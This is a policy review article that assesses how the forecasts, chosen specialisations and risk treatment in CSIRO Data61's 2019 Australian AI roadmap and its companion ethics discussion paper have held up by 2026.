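# CSIRO's 2019 AI roadmap: how its forecasts, priorities and treatment of risk have held up

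## What was CSIRO's 2019 AI roadmap, and how was it made?

In November 2019 the Australian Government released *Artificial Intelligence: Solving problems, growing the economy and improving our quality of life*, a 68-page roadmap for artificial intelligence (AI) written by Data61 and AlphaBeta, an economics consultancy. Data61 is the data and digital research arm of the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO), Australia's national science agency. It dates from 2015, when NICTA, a national research centre for information technology, merged into CSIRO. The roadmap forecasts what AI could be worth and how many specialists Australian industry would need by 2030, proposes that the country specialise in three fields, and lists foundations to support the whole effort. Most of the material on ethics is in a separate document.

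*Artificial Intelligence* (Hajkowicz, Karimi and colleagues, 2019) defines AI as "a collection of interrelated technologies used to solve problems autonomously" and to perform tasks without explicit human guidance. It treats machine learning, which is software that learns from data instead of following hand-written rules, as the core of AI and groups computer vision, language technologies, robotics, automated planning and expert systems around it. It compares AI to electricity, as a "general purpose technology" that nearly every industry can use. The report came out three years before ChatGPT, and most of its examples are machines built for one task, such as a robot that pulls weeds, a classifier that spots skin cancer or a driverless ore truck.

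### The commission

The roadmap came out of the federal budget of May 2018, which set aside $29.9 million over four years for AI and machine learning (sums here are in Australian dollars). Computerworld reported at the time that the money would pay for a technology roadmap, a standards framework and a national AI ethics framework, along with research projects, PhD scholarships and school programs.

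Most of the money, $25.0 million, was allotted to the Cooperative Research Centres Program, which brings companies and researchers together on joint projects, according to the budget statement of the Department of Industry, Innovation and Science. That left $4.9 million for everything else, including the three documents. Standards Australia, the national standards body, got $0.1 million for its share of the work, according to the Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2018). Data61 took on both the roadmap and the ethics framework. Its ethics discussion paper came out in April 2019, and the government launched eight voluntary AI Ethics Principles in November, a week before the roadmap came out.

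Karen Andrews, then Minister for Industry, Science and Technology, released the roadmap on 15 November at Techtonic, a national AI summit in Canberra. In her *Opening keynote at Techtonic* she called it "the Government's AI Roadmap". The government had funded it and, according to CSIRO, the industry department co-developed it. But Hajkowicz and colleagues gave it a more modest purpose, "to inform the Australian Government's consideration of potential directions". The roadmap was advice and did not bind the government to spend money or change a law, so the government did not break a promise merely by failing to act on a proposal.

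### The authors, and the confusion with CSIRO Futures

The roadmap has twelve authors. Six worked at Data61, five at AlphaBeta, and one in the Queensland Government's Office of the Chief Entrepreneur. The lead author, Stefan Hajkowicz, directed Data61's Insight Team. A conference programme from April 2019, Creative Innovation Global's *Dr Stefan Hajkowicz* (2019), lists him as research leader of both the roadmap and the ethics project.

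The Insight Team practised strategic foresight, the structured study of possible futures to guide present decisions. Hajkowicz said in an interview, Mechanical Dolphin's *Scenario Planning*, that the team ran data through AI tools and built narratives from the results to help clients make decisions. Foresight need not include forecasts, and the team more often wrote up "megatrends" or sets of contrasting scenarios. CSIRO's list of its reports includes a 2017 study of distributed ledgers (the technology behind Bitcoin) with four scenarios for the Australian economy, one of which is collapse. The AI roadmap presents only a single upward path.

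The roadmap came from CSIRO's Data61, though people often attribute it to CSIRO Futures, the agency's strategic advisory arm. The mistake is easy to make because CSIRO Futures also publishes industry roadmaps. One of them, CSIRO's *Cyber Security* (2018), describes CSIRO Futures and Data61 separately and lists James Deverell as the director of CSIRO Futures. The AI roadmap credits only Data61 among CSIRO's units, lists Hajkowicz as its contact, and appears on CSIRO's website among the Insight Team's reports. Hajkowicz's career may have added to the confusion, because his earlier work led to the creation of CSIRO Futures, according to a bookseller's biography, Press Warehouse's *Stefan Hajkowicz*.

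### How the authors worked

The roadmap has no methods chapter, but its acknowledgements and remarks elsewhere in the text indicate that the method had six main parts.

**Consultation.** A steering committee of experts from industry, government and community organisations guided the research. Hundreds of people attended either workshops in Sydney, Brisbane, Melbourne and Perth or Data61's conference. The roadmap lists eight peer reviewers, five of them affiliated with Data61. Government staff also commented on drafts.

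CSIRO's roadmap reviewed other countries' national AI strategies and counted $86 billion in announced programs across 14 advanced economies, most of it public money.

Hajkowicz and colleagues surveyed 72 Australian AI start-ups, but do not explain how they chose them or how many others declined. Of the 72, 84% reported adapting or developing new algorithms instead of only using ready-made tools. The companies also reported difficulty finding skilled staff, raising money, dealing with cautious customers and getting access to markets. Because the selection is unexplained and the companies were describing themselves, the 84% is weak evidence of how inventive the sector was.

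The roadmap includes an inventory of 285 uses of AI in Australia: 152 by companies, 93 by governments and 40 by research organisations. The inventory supports the claim that AI was already in wide use, but it doesn't show how well any of these uses worked.

The workforce forecast is the roadmap's main original quantitative work. Hajkowicz and colleagues analysed over 4 million Australian job advertisements published since 2014 and classed 5,200 of them as closely related to AI. They cross-referenced these with other datasets and estimated that Australia had 6,600 AI specialists, up from 650 in 2014. They projected that it would need 32,000 to 161,000 by 2030, about five to 24 times the starting figure. They attributed the wide range to uncertainty about scientific progress and how fast industry would adopt AI. They did not publish their rule for classing an advertisement as AI or the growth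 assumptions behind either end of the range, so readers cannot reproduce the calculation from the text.

The roadmap's main economic figures came from consultancies. PwC estimated that AI could be worth $22.17 trillion to the world economy by 2030. McKinsey estimated that digital technologies in general could be worth $140 billion to $250 billion to Australian GDP by 2025. The most widely repeated figure, $315 billion for Australia by 2028, comes from a 2018 study by AlphaBeta and Data61, the two organisations that also wrote the roadmap. It too covers digital technologies "including AI", not AI alone. AlphaBeta's earlier work also supplied estimates of the size of the technology sector and of several of the export markets that the roadmap recommends. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but a reader could easily think they confirm one another independently, when a good part of them is one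 firm's work cited several times.

### What it proposed

The roadmap's central proposal was that Australia should specialise, and Hajkowicz and colleagues named three fields for it to focus on. Larry Marshall, CSIRO's chief executive, told the trade journalist Riley that Australia could not compete if it tried "to boil the ocean", so it should put more effort into fewer things (*AI roadmap points to co-creation*).

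- **Health, ageing and disability.** Health spending had reached $181 billion in 2016–17 and was growing faster than real incomes. The authors pointed to earlier diagnosis, sensors that let older people stay at home, and Australian inventions such as the bionic eye.
- **Cities, towns and infrastructure.** This covers transport, energy, water and construction. The case rested on road deaths (1,137 in 2018), congestion and cost overruns, and on Australian products such as SCATS, a traffic-signal system in use in 27 countries.
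- **Natural resources and environment.** Here the authors had farming, mining and conservation in mind. Australia already had some of the world's most automated mines, along with an ageing farm workforce and a serious problem with herbicide-resistant weeds.

They gave three criteria for choosing the fields: an existing strength where Australia has a comparative advantage, a large problem to solve at home, and a chance to export the solution. Each field's chapter addresses the criteria in turn. The roadmap has no scoring and no list of fields that were considered and dropped, so readers can see that the three chosen fields meet the criteria, but not that they meet them better than, say, finance or education would have. The authors called this "an early and emerging analysis" and expected to refine it. They also acknowledged that the biggest danger in specialising is picking the wrong field,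 and that many valuable breakthroughs come by luck.

The chosen areas were close to CSIRO's existing work. A year earlier, the agency had announced a $19 million AI research program aimed at food, health, energy and resources, the environment and security. Marshall told Riley that this money was going into the roadmap's three areas.

Specialisation was one of the roadmap's three broad strategies. Another was "mission-directed" research, which starts from a measurable national goal. The roadmap's example was a British target of 50,000 more early cancer diagnoses a year by 2030. The third was to link existing institutions in "ecosystems" instead of building new ones.

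Hajkowicz and colleagues described a path to 2030 in four stages. In the first, companies and governments experiment with prototypes and work out what to build or buy. In the second, a workforce with AI skills emerges. In the third, productivity and quality of life improve as AI enters business processes and public services. In the fourth, new industries appear, Australia exports its AI, and "millions of workers get new and better jobs". The roadmap gives no dates for individual stages, so it is hard to tell whether the country is on schedule.

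Underneath all this lay seven foundations:

1. a specialist AI workforce;
2. help for other workers whose jobs would change;
3. access to data, with rules for governing it;
4. public trust in AI;
5. more research and development;
6. better digital infrastructure and cybersecurity;
7. standards, including ethical ones.

The roadmap says only that government, industry and community "should consider taking action" in these areas. It gives no budget, deadline or responsible agency for any of them.

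### Forecasts, recommendations and illustrations

The roadmap mixes statements of quite different kinds, and it would be a mistake to mark them all by the same test.

A forecast gives a quantity and a date, and events can prove it wrong. The roadmap's forecasts include 32,000 to 161,000 specialists by 2030 and 758,700 workers in information and communications technology by 2023, the latter from Deloitte Access Economics. The roadmap states some of its forecasts inconsistently, so anyone checking them must first decide which version to use. In the list of "quick facts" at the front, industry needs up to 161,000 *new* specialists, but in the chapter on skills, 161,000 is the top of the range for the whole workforce. The $315 billion is in one place a value "by 2028" and in another an extra gain over 2020 to 2030.

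The roadmap's three specialisations and seven foundations are recommendations, not forecasts, so they can't come true or false. They can be judged by whether anybody followed them and whether they were good advice given what people knew in 2019. If Australia never became a large exporter of farm robots, that might mean the advice was poor, or only that nobody acted on it.

An illustration shows a benefit that AI might bring, usually with "could" or "can" and seldom with a date. Most of the quick facts after the first three are illustrations. A weeding robot from the Queensland University of Technology, AgBot II, "could save" farmers $1.3 billion a year. A system from Stanford University matched 21 dermatologists at recognising skin cancer. Data61 had placed 2,400 sensors on the Sydney Harbour Bridge to guide maintenance. The fair test of an illustration is whether the example was real and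 involved AI. The examples vary a good deal. The driverless trucks in the Pilbara mines were already hauling ore. When two teenagers were rescued from the surf in 2018, a drone dropped them a flotation device, but the roadmap mentions AI only as something that such drones "can be equipped with".

### Reception at launch

The complaint that the roadmap presented AI as a cure-all comes from an iTnews headline, *Data61's new roadmap touts AI as national panacea*. The article itself is milder. Its only dig is that the "visionary" roadmap rested, "handily", on examples already on the market or close to it.

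The headline was about half fair. The roadmap's introduction says AI may be key to solving climate change, antibiotic-resistant bacteria, road accidents, cancer and shortages of food, water and energy, and "AI can help" appears four times in the next chapter. Later, the roadmap is more cautious, saying that many proposed AI systems were early ideas that nobody could yet apply safely or effectively, and that fully automated cars still needed scientific breakthroughs. Andrews expressed less doubt in her launch speech, promising that AI would "create jobs, not destroy them".

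Other critics thought Australia was late. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, wrote of "heady projections and aspirational forecasts" and contrasted them with a Deloitte survey in which only 22% of Australian companies hoped to use AI to widen a lead or leapfrog competitors, against 55% in China. It also quoted Mary-Anne Williams, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney, who saw little independent evidence that Australia "punches above its weight in AI". Her comment concerns the roadmap's first criterion, existing strength, which the roadmap supported mainly with examples.

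The response from business was more favourable. The Committee for Melbourne's *A Federal Government Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) called the three specialisations "helpful initial guidance", although Data61 had a seat on the steering committee of that group's AI taskforce. The Labor opposition criticised the budget more than CSIRO's roadmap. Its innovation spokeswoman, Clare O'Neil, told Riley that the policy discussion had come late and without enough resources, and that $29.9 million over four years was 0.1% of what China was investing.

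## Have its forecasts and priorities held up?

Most of the roadmap's main numbers can't be called simply right or wrong. Some are comparisons between the real economy and a hypothetical one, and whether the workforce forecast was right depends on who counts as an AI worker.

| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $315 billion for Australia from digital technologies | 2028 | Assumes that Australia catches up with other rich countries | Untestable for AI |
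| $22.17 trillion for the world from AI | 2030 | Compares the world with one where AI stands still | Too early |
| 758,700 technology workers in Australia | 2023 | Passed in 2019 | Met, but far too low |
| 75 million jobs lost and 133 million created worldwide | 2022 | Job statistics don't show which changes AI caused | Untestable |
| 32,000 to 161,000 AI specialists in Australia | 2030 | Over 33,000 in 2023, on one count | Low end met on that count, high end too early |
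| Half of internet searches by voice | 2020 | Most people kept typing | Missed |

### The economic figures

The $315 billion is a ten-year total. AlphaBeta's *Digital Innovation* (2018) estimated that digital technology had been worth 7.4% of GDP to Australia since 2000, compared with 11.2% in advanced economies generally. The consultancy assumed that Australia would gradually close this gap by 2028, added up the extra GDP from each year, and discounted it at 10% a year to get a present value. The roadmap's "by 2028" therefore matches the source, but the 2020 to 2030 range it also gives does not.

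AlphaBeta's appendix has no yearly figures. As a rough estimate, if the gain grew by the same amount each year, a present value of $315 billion would mean about $11 billion of extra GDP in the first year and about $108 billion in the tenth.

Nobody will be able to look up in 2028 whether this estimate came true. It is a gross figure, so it doesn't subtract any older business that digital technology displaces, and it depends on Australia catching up. It also covers personal computers, software and internet connections as well as AI. Hajkowicz and colleagues cited it as evidence that AI could raise productivity, but in the advanced economies that AlphaBeta studied, half of the value was the output of digital industries.

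Later statistics don't settle the matter, because the total depends heavily on what it includes. Information Age's *Australia's tech workforce shrinks for first time* reported that Deloitte estimated the technology industry's contribution to the economy at $142 billion for 2025, and the contribution of digital skills across the whole workforce at $476 billion. Neither figure measures the gain from catching up with global leaders. AlphaBeta's estimates of that gain also varied. The roadmap repeats one of $207 billion a year if the technology sector grew on par with global leaders, while a chart by AlphaBeta (2019) shows the sector adding $50 billion a year by 2037 if Australia caught up with them.

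The $22.17 trillion is PwC's estimate of how much larger the world economy would be in 2030 than if AI made no further progress. Even in 2030, economists won't be able to check this directly, because they will observe only one of those two worlds. Larry Marshall's foreword to the roadmap gives a figure of $13 trillion for the same year, and the roadmap does not explain the difference.

Hajkowicz and colleagues hoped that AI would be "the missing ingredient in the productivity equation". Australian productivity growth had run at about half its 30-year average in the decade before the roadmap, and it has not recovered. Output per hour worked rose during the pandemic, fell back, and in 2025 was close to its 2019 level. The roadmap put no date on its productivity stage, so these figures don't refute it, but they have yet to show the "major productivity gains" it described.

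The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, estimated in 2025 that AI would raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over the next decade, worth about $116 billion. That figure appears to be the yearly gain at the end of the decade, since 4.3% of Australia's annual output is about $116 billion. AlphaBeta's forecast, as reconstructed above, was for all digital technology to add a similar amount by 2028. The commission therefore expected a similar gain from AI alone, but about seven years later.

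### Technology jobs

The forecast of 758,700 technology workers came from the 2018 edition of *Digital Pulse*, an annual report by Deloitte Access Economics for the Australian Computer Society (ACS). The forecast was already going out of date when the roadmap came out. In *ACS Australia's Digital Pulse 2019*, Deloitte put the workforce at 723,334 in 2018, up 9.1% in a year, but warned that part of the rise was probably sampling noise. The next edition, *ACS Australia's Digital Pulse* (2020), put the workforce at 772,100 in 2019.

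The total was 927,900 after growth in 2022, according to FST Media's *What are key expectations of tech bodies ahead of the Budget 2023* (2023). That is 22% above the forecast for 2023. The roadmap forecast about 20,000 extra workers a year, but the average from 2017 to 2022 was about 53,000.

More recent forecasts in the same series were instead too high. ACS (2024) expected the workforce to reach a million by the end of August 2024, but Deloitte counted 967,000 workers in 2025, down from the year before for the first time on record. DISR's *Digital Technology Jobs Update* (2026), a briefing to ministers from the federal industry department, used a different definition and counted 999,053 technology-related jobs in February 2026, up 4.4% in a year.

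The briefing also shows how much a projection can depend on the period used to estimate growth. The government wants 1.2 million such jobs by 2030. If growth continues at its average rate over the last eight quarters, the country will fall about 71,000 jobs short. It could reach the target by May 2027 at the average rate of the last four quarters.

Two of the roadmap's other claims about technology work have held up less well. The roadmap predicted that many of these jobs would spread from the big cities to regional centres, but ACS put the regional share of the technology workforce at 14% in 2024, up only about one percentage point in ten years. It also said that demand for AI workers already exceeded supply. By late 2026, only six technology occupations were short of workers, according to the headline of Information Age's *Only six tech jobs now face worker shortages in Australia* (2026).

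### The AI workforce forecast, worked through

The forecast of AI specialists is the one that Data61 and AlphaBeta made themselves, so it is the fairest test of their work. They started from 6,600 specialists in 2019 and projected a workforce of 32,000 to 161,000 in 2030, eleven years later. The annual growth rates this implies are:

- low end: (32,000 ÷ 6,600)^(1/11) − 1 ≈ 15%
- high end: (161,000 ÷ 6,600)^(1/11) − 1 ≈ 34%

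At those rates Australia would have about 18,000 to 50,000 AI specialists by late 2026. The roadmap also describes the 161,000 as *new* workers, and Information Age reported the whole range that way in 2019, as 32,000 to 161,000 additional people. That reading changes the range for late 2026 only slightly, to about 20,000 to 52,000.

Even the roadmap's high-end forecast was for the AI workforce to grow much more slowly than before. By the roadmap's figures, that workforce had grown from 650 to 6,600 between 2014 and 2019, or about 59% a year. Some slowing is normal as a field gets larger.

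The Tech Council of Australia (2024), an industry lobby group, estimated that the AI workforce grew from around 800 in 2014 to over 33,000 in 2023. That is already above the roadmap's low figure for 2030, and well above the 21,000 or so that the path to its high figure of 161,000 would imply for 2023. On this evidence the forecast was too cautious, and the high figure no longer looks implausible.

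The two organisations may not have been counting the same people. Hajkowicz and colleagues meant specialists in fields such as computer vision, robotics and language technology. The Tech Council of Australia's *Meeting the AI Skills Boom* (2024), which Microsoft, LinkedIn and Workday sponsored, has chapters on "governing" and "managing" occupations, so its forecast of up to 200,000 AI jobs by 2030 presumably includes those too. But the two counts for 2014 are close, and steady growth between the Tech Council's two figures would give about 6,300 workers in 2019, near the roadmap's 6,600. The definitions may therefore have differed less in the early years than the chapter titles suggest, perhaps because there were few AI governance jobs to count.

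The roadmap gives much larger numbers for related groups: 301,000 "data scientists" in 2017, and about 500,000 technology workers with the right foundations to specialise in AI. If an AI worker is anyone who uses AI at work, there are millions, as ACS counted 5.4 million Australians using generative AI at work in 2024. The forecast is only useful with a fixed definition of "AI worker", and CSIRO never published one.

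### Jobs lost, jobs created and who uses AI

The roadmap relied on the World Economic Forum for its forecast of AI's effect on other jobs. The Forum expected 75 million jobs to disappear worldwide by 2022 and 133 million to appear. This is hard to check because employment statistics record how many people work in each occupation, not why the number changed, and the pandemic fell in the middle of the forecast period.

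One alternative is to ask employers, as the Australian Bureau of Statistics did for *AI has low impact on job vacancies in August* (2026). About 82% of businesses reported that AI had no effect on their vacancies, 4% that it had reduced them, and under 1% that it had increased them. In media and telecommunications, 16% reported a reduction. These figures are shares of businesses and cover vacancies rather than jobs, so they don't show a net gain or loss of jobs. But more businesses reported a reduction than an increase, which is some evidence against the Forum's forecast and Karen Andrews's promise about jobs at the launch.

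Information Age reported that a government study had found no widespread job losses from AI, although AI was a stated factor in layoffs at Telstra, Atlassian, WiseTech and Afterpay. Hajkowicz and colleagues had listed WiseTech and Afterpay among the companies whose heavy investment in digital technology and AI was helping the economy grow, which is compatible with the layoffs.

The general prediction that AI would spread widely has held up. Xinhua's *Over 13 mln Australians use AI in daily lives* (2026), citing the 2026 annual report of the federal agency Jobs and Skills Australia, reports that an estimated 13.6 million Australians use AI tools daily. Over 60% of people surveyed had used AI for information and advice, and 39% had used it to produce content for work or study. Businesses have been slower to adopt AI. In the ACS report, only 15% of workers thought their employer was an innovator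 or early adopter of generative AI, the second-lowest share among 13 Asia-Pacific markets.

### The three specialisations

The roadmap does not list rejected fields, but AlphaBeta's 2018 study comes close to supplying such a list. AlphaBeta chose eight opportunities for Australia from a longer list and estimated the size of each market in the Asia-Pacific by 2028. Five fit within the roadmap's three fields: precision healthcare, digital agriculture, urban management, the security of physical infrastructure, and mineral exploration and production. The other three were supply chain integrity, "proactive government" and legal informatics, meaning the use of AI to automate legal, compliance and administrative work.

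The last two consist largely of reading and writing documents, the kind of work that generative AI soon changed most visibly. AlphaBeta valued the legal market at $10 billion to $15 billion, and urban management, which the roadmap kept, at $5 billion to $10 billion. Australia might not have done well in legal AI, but CSIRO had a language-based option in a study that the roadmap cites repeatedly, and preferred fields with sensors, machines and medical images.

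Market sizes were in any case weak support for the choice, because they measure what all suppliers together might sell, and none of the roadmap's export figures is an estimate of Australia's share. The research it cites in favour of specialisation is also weak support. One European study found that countries grew faster when they specialised in research-intensive and leading-edge industries, but it isn't clear that applying AI to farming or road traffic counts as this kind of specialisation.

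Natural resources had the best evidence of existing strength. Most new underground coal mines in Australia used CSIRO's longwall automation, which guides the machines that cut coal along a seam, and five global mining companies had licensed it. In the cities field, the Adelaide company Cohda Wireless supplied over 60% of the world's trials of communication between vehicles and roadside equipment. This was a large share of a small market, because the figure covers trials rather than sales.

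Health now has one of Australia's better-known AI companies, Harrison.ai, which makes software that reads medical scans and raised US$112 million in 2025. The roadmap deserves little credit for it, since the company dates from 2018, but it is the sort of firm the roadmap was meant to encourage.

The specialisations did not receive large-scale public funding. The government's 2021 AI Action Plan came with $124.1 million in new funding, but much of it was for general purposes such as a National AI Centre and graduate training. Deloitte estimates that technology exports rose from $8 billion in 2022–23 to $12 billion in 2024–25. Those totals cover all technology, so they don't show whether Australia became an exporter of AI in the three fields.

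The largest sums went instead to data centres, which serve hospitals, mines and law firms equally well. In 2025 Amazon alone announced that it would spend $20 billion on data centres in Australia over five years, about 160 times the new money in the 2021 plan. According to the Deloitte report that Information Age covered, Australia also still trails in private investment in AI, and would need an extra $13 billion a year to match countries such as the United States, Israel and Singapore relative to GDP.

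The roadmap's case for concentrating on a few fields has held up better than its choice of fields. Australia could not have outspent the American laboratories, and knowledge of mining or medicine is still useful to anyone applying AI in those fields. But the roadmap assumed that each industry would need its own AI, with its own algorithms and specialists. General-purpose models have weakened that assumption, because one model can draft a contract, write software and summarise a patient's notes.

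### Language models, computing power and foreign developers

The roadmap does cover language technology. CSIRO's Data61 correctly expected its use to "grow considerably over the coming decade", but the evidence was poor. Data61 relied on a forecast from the marketing press that half of all internet searches would be by voice by 2020, which was only weeks away when the roadmap came out.

Hajkowicz and colleagues made a better guess about mental health chatbots. Lifeline, a crisis support charity, had launched one on Twitter in 2017, and the team expected such systems to hold "much more realistic and helpful conversations" as the technology improved. They did not consider that the same improvement might matter to lawyers, programmers or teachers.

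The roadmap also came close to generative AI in its description of computer vision, where it called a 2014 method for producing authentic-looking images a "major breakthrough". It suggested no use for the method and made no forecast about it. Text generation was also in the news. Ten days before the roadmap's launch, OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs on almost any subject. Hardly anyone in 2019 predicted how quickly such models would improve, so it would be harsh to fault the roadmap for missing ChatGPT. It is fairer to say that the roadmap included the central idea, generating new content, but treated it as one technique among many.

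The omission of computing power is harder to excuse. The infrastructure chapter mentions a need for "secure high performance computing", then turns to rural internet access, with the example of farm robots that can't work without a connection. It describes two government programs for regional telecommunications, but not how much computing Australian AI would need, who would own it or how much electricity it would use. Elsewhere, the roadmap discusses electricity as something AI could help people use more efficiently. Computing power was not an obscure subject, since AlphaBeta's study had included high-performance computing and custom hardware among the technologies behind its eight opportunities.

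Hajkowicz and colleagues did see how large the foreign developers had become. All Australian businesses spent $16.7 billion on research and development in 2015–16, while Amazon alone was spending $31 billion a year and Alphabet $22 billion. They concluded that these companies would "compete with Australian companies at home and abroad". They have, but they matter more to most Australian businesses as suppliers, because a local firm's AI product often runs on an American model in an American company's data centre. The roadmap has advice on keeping up with rivals but very little on what to do if a supplier raises its prices or withdraws a service.

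### Driverless cars and cybercrime

The roadmap was more cautious than many of its contemporaries on two subjects. One was fully automated cars, where its caution was justified. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American and Chinese cities, but only within set areas, and nobody sells a car that can drive itself anywhere in all conditions. The roadmap's chapter on cities lacks this caution. It quotes a forecast of US$173 billion for the automated vehicle market by 2030 and refers to "countless niches" for Australia. AlphaBeta had been blunter a year earlier, writing that Australia had pioneered self-driving machines in its mines and then let other countries turn the technology into cars.

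The roadmap also warned that criminals would use AI "to create new forms of risk and vulnerability". Criminals now use AI to write convincing scam messages and imitate people's voices. The warning was correct, but it was a single sentence with no number or date, so it was not much of a forecast.

### CSIRO's later foresight

CSIRO's next large foresight study to deal with AI, *Our Future World*, came out in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT. Hajkowicz was again a co-author. The study returned to the team's usual method and described seven global megatrends, including "increasingly autonomous", about the spread of AI and robotics through industry. Such broad trends were less likely to prove wrong, but they gave governments little warning that a chatbot was about to become the most widely used form of AI.

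In 2024, CSIRO published a report on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The report discussed whether Australia should build its own models or rely on foreign ones, a question the roadmap had not addressed. By then, millions of Australians were already using foreign models at work.

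## What did it say about the risks of AI, and what did it leave out?

The roadmap's main passage on risk is a section on building public trust, in which Hajkowicz and colleagues gave three reasons people might hesitate to use AI. Users give up some control to a machine, so they need to believe it will do the job at least as well as a person. Many systems hold private data, which they could leak or delete. And AI is often a "black box", so users can't check for themselves that a product is doing what it should.

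All three can lead to real harm, but the roadmap describes them as a "trust hurdle" that developers must clear before consumers "use (and buy) their products". Its main example is driverless cars. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The American Automobile Association then found that 64% of millennials would not ride in a self-driving car, up from 49%. The roadmap reports the survey results but does not explain why the crash happened.

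Raising trust in AI and reducing its dangers are different aims, though they overlap. Hajkowicz and colleagues took their remedies from a German study of self-driving trucks, care robots and other products. Some remedies, such as scientific reviews and visible trials, might expose a fault, but others, such as product manuals and a good company reputation, could make people more confident in a system without making it safer.

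The roadmap is similarly gentle on privacy. A London hospital gave Google's DeepMind 1.6 million patient records to develop a system for detecting kidney injuries. The British privacy regulator found that the trial broke data protection law, as is clear from the titles of both sources the roadmap cites, but Hajkowicz and colleagues wrote that the regulator "identified some concerns" about awareness and consent.

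The roadmap also notes that handing tasks from people to AI increases cybersecurity hazards, and it calls for new standards in areas including safety, explainability and autonomy. It gives ethics only a few sentences. It says AI could make decisions fairer but "comes with risks for negative outcomes", and refers readers to Data61's April 2019 discussion paper for those risks.

### The ethics discussion paper

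*Artificial Intelligence: Australia's Ethics Framework* (Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2019) was much franker about harm than the roadmap, although Hajkowicz co-wrote both. It explained that the car in the Uber crash relied on its human operator to brake in an emergency but did not alert the operator when braking was necessary.

Most of the paper consists of cases like this. One is COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high risk about twice as often as white ones. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate. Both findings could be correct because they rest on different definitions of fairness. Dawson and colleagues explained that some of these definitions contradict each other mathematically,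 so designers have to choose between them.

Another case shows why keeping a human in charge isn't enough. When an oil pipeline burst in Michigan in 2010, an automated system warned the operators, but they thought a planned shutdown had caused the warnings and twice tried to pump more oil. The leak went on for over 17 hours. The operators were experienced, but used to frequent alarms that turned out to be harmless.

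From such cases the authors derived eight draft principles. An AI system should:

1. produce benefits greater than its costs;
2. do no harm;
3. comply with the law;
4. protect privacy;
5. avoid unfair discrimination;
6. be transparent, so that people know when an algorithm affects them;
7. allow people to challenge its decisions;
8. have identifiable people who are accountable for it.

The paper proposes nine methods for putting the principles into practice, including impact assessments, outside reviews and ways to appeal. It also has a sample table that rates risks by their likelihood and severity. A "possible" harm with "major" consequences is high risk, which calls for legal advice, external review and a detailed plan for appeals. For "extreme" risks, the table lists no precautions, only the words "unacceptable risk".

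### What the critics said

ATSE, the national academy of technology and engineering, called the paper "an excellent piece of work", and the University of Melbourne supported its attempt to account for both risks and opportunities. The Law Council of Australia saw important benefits in AI but also "significant risks and challenges". Carolyn McKay, of the University of Sydney, argued that the list of principles omitted legitimacy. People obey the law voluntarily partly because they accept the courts' authority, and that acceptance depends on the courts being able to justify what they require.

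Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, were more critical. They reported that a coalition of privacy experts thought the paper fundamentally misunderstood Australian privacy law, and they objected that most of the case studies were foreign. They were mistaken in writing that the paper did not refer to legal limits on automated decisions such as Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation, since it discusses that article twice.

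Their more serious objection was that almost none of the AI principles they reviewed, from Australia or elsewhere, were legally binding. They warned of "ethics washing", in which governments and companies publish principles but keep using AI unethically. Dawson and colleagues had partly conceded the point, writing that an ethical framework alone "will not ensure the safe and ethical development and use of AI". But they also passed on warnings from people they had consulted that too much regulation would drive innovation offshore.

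They added that slow regulatory change had already hindered potentially life-saving AI. Their source is a BBC report titled "Google DeepMind NHS app test broke UK privacy law", about the same hospital trial that the roadmap describes. The trial broke an existing law, which is poor evidence that regulators were too slow to change the rules.

### The voluntary principles in practice

The final AI Ethics Principles of November 2019 kept fairness, privacy, transparency, contestability and accountability. The government replaced "net benefits" with human, societal and environmental wellbeing, dropped "do no harm" and legal compliance as separate principles, and added human-centred values and "reliability and safety". Under the safety principle, AI systems should "reliably operate in accordance with their intended purpose". This standard is better suited to a system built to read X-rays than to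 a general-purpose model, which has no single intended purpose.

Karen Andrews wanted the principles to "embed our values" in the technology, iTnews reported in *Federal govt to create AI ethics guidelines*. The principles are voluntary, so that depends on companies applying them and knowing whether they have done so.

The Responsible AI Index, a survey of Australian organisations, suggests that many don't know whether they are using AI responsibly. In the 2022 edition, 82% of businesses believed they were, but fewer than 24% had measures in place to ensure it. In 2024, 78% believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, but the survey found they were right in only 29% of cases. On average, organisations had adopted 12 of the 38 responsible practices in the survey.

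The index can't show whether the principles made any difference, because it has no figures from before 2019. Companies might have done even less without them. But the index is fairly strong evidence against relying on companies to assess themselves, since most of those that thought they were doing well were wrong.

### Advanced AI in the two documents

The roadmap does not discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities across most fields. It also does not discuss catastrophic accidents or the possibility of people losing control of an AI system altogether. Where it mentions giving up control, it is referring to cases like a driver letting the car steer. It covers misuse only in the sentence on cybercriminals.

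Dawson and colleagues mentioned general AI mostly to set it aside. They limited their paper to civilian uses of "narrow AI", which performs a specific function. In their introduction they wrote that general AI was not a likely prospect "by 2030", but in their summary they called it unlikely "in the coming few decades". The second forecast covers a much longer period and now looks much harder to defend, given the range of work that general-purpose models can do.

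CSIRO's review of other ethical frameworks covered some of the literature on advanced AI. It described a research agenda from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute about protecting humanity from extreme risks. It also cited a chapter by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but called the chapter's material on superintelligent machines "out of scope". One set of guidelines that it listed in full includes a duty to shut down any AI system that people can no longer control. CSIRO's own eight principles included none of these ideas.

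The review also covers the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 from a 2017 conference of AI researchers. Dawson and colleagues summarised the 13 on ethics and values but did not describe the last group, on longer-term issues, which calls for planning against catastrophic risks and for strict controls on AI systems that can improve themselves.

That group is relevant to an odd sentence in the roadmap's conclusion, "AI is already coding its own AI." Hajkowicz and colleagues gave no source or example. They may have had in mind tools such as Google's AutoML, which automatically searched for good neural network designs within limits that engineers set. They offered the claim as a reason why "the world is waking up to AI" and went straight on to productivity and quality of life, although if they believed it, they also had reason to ask who checks the code.

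The roadmap left risk to the discussion paper, which left out advanced AI. Hajkowicz worked on both, so the omission is unlikely to have been a failure to coordinate. The authors probably thought advanced AI was too remote a subject to be useful to Australian businesses.

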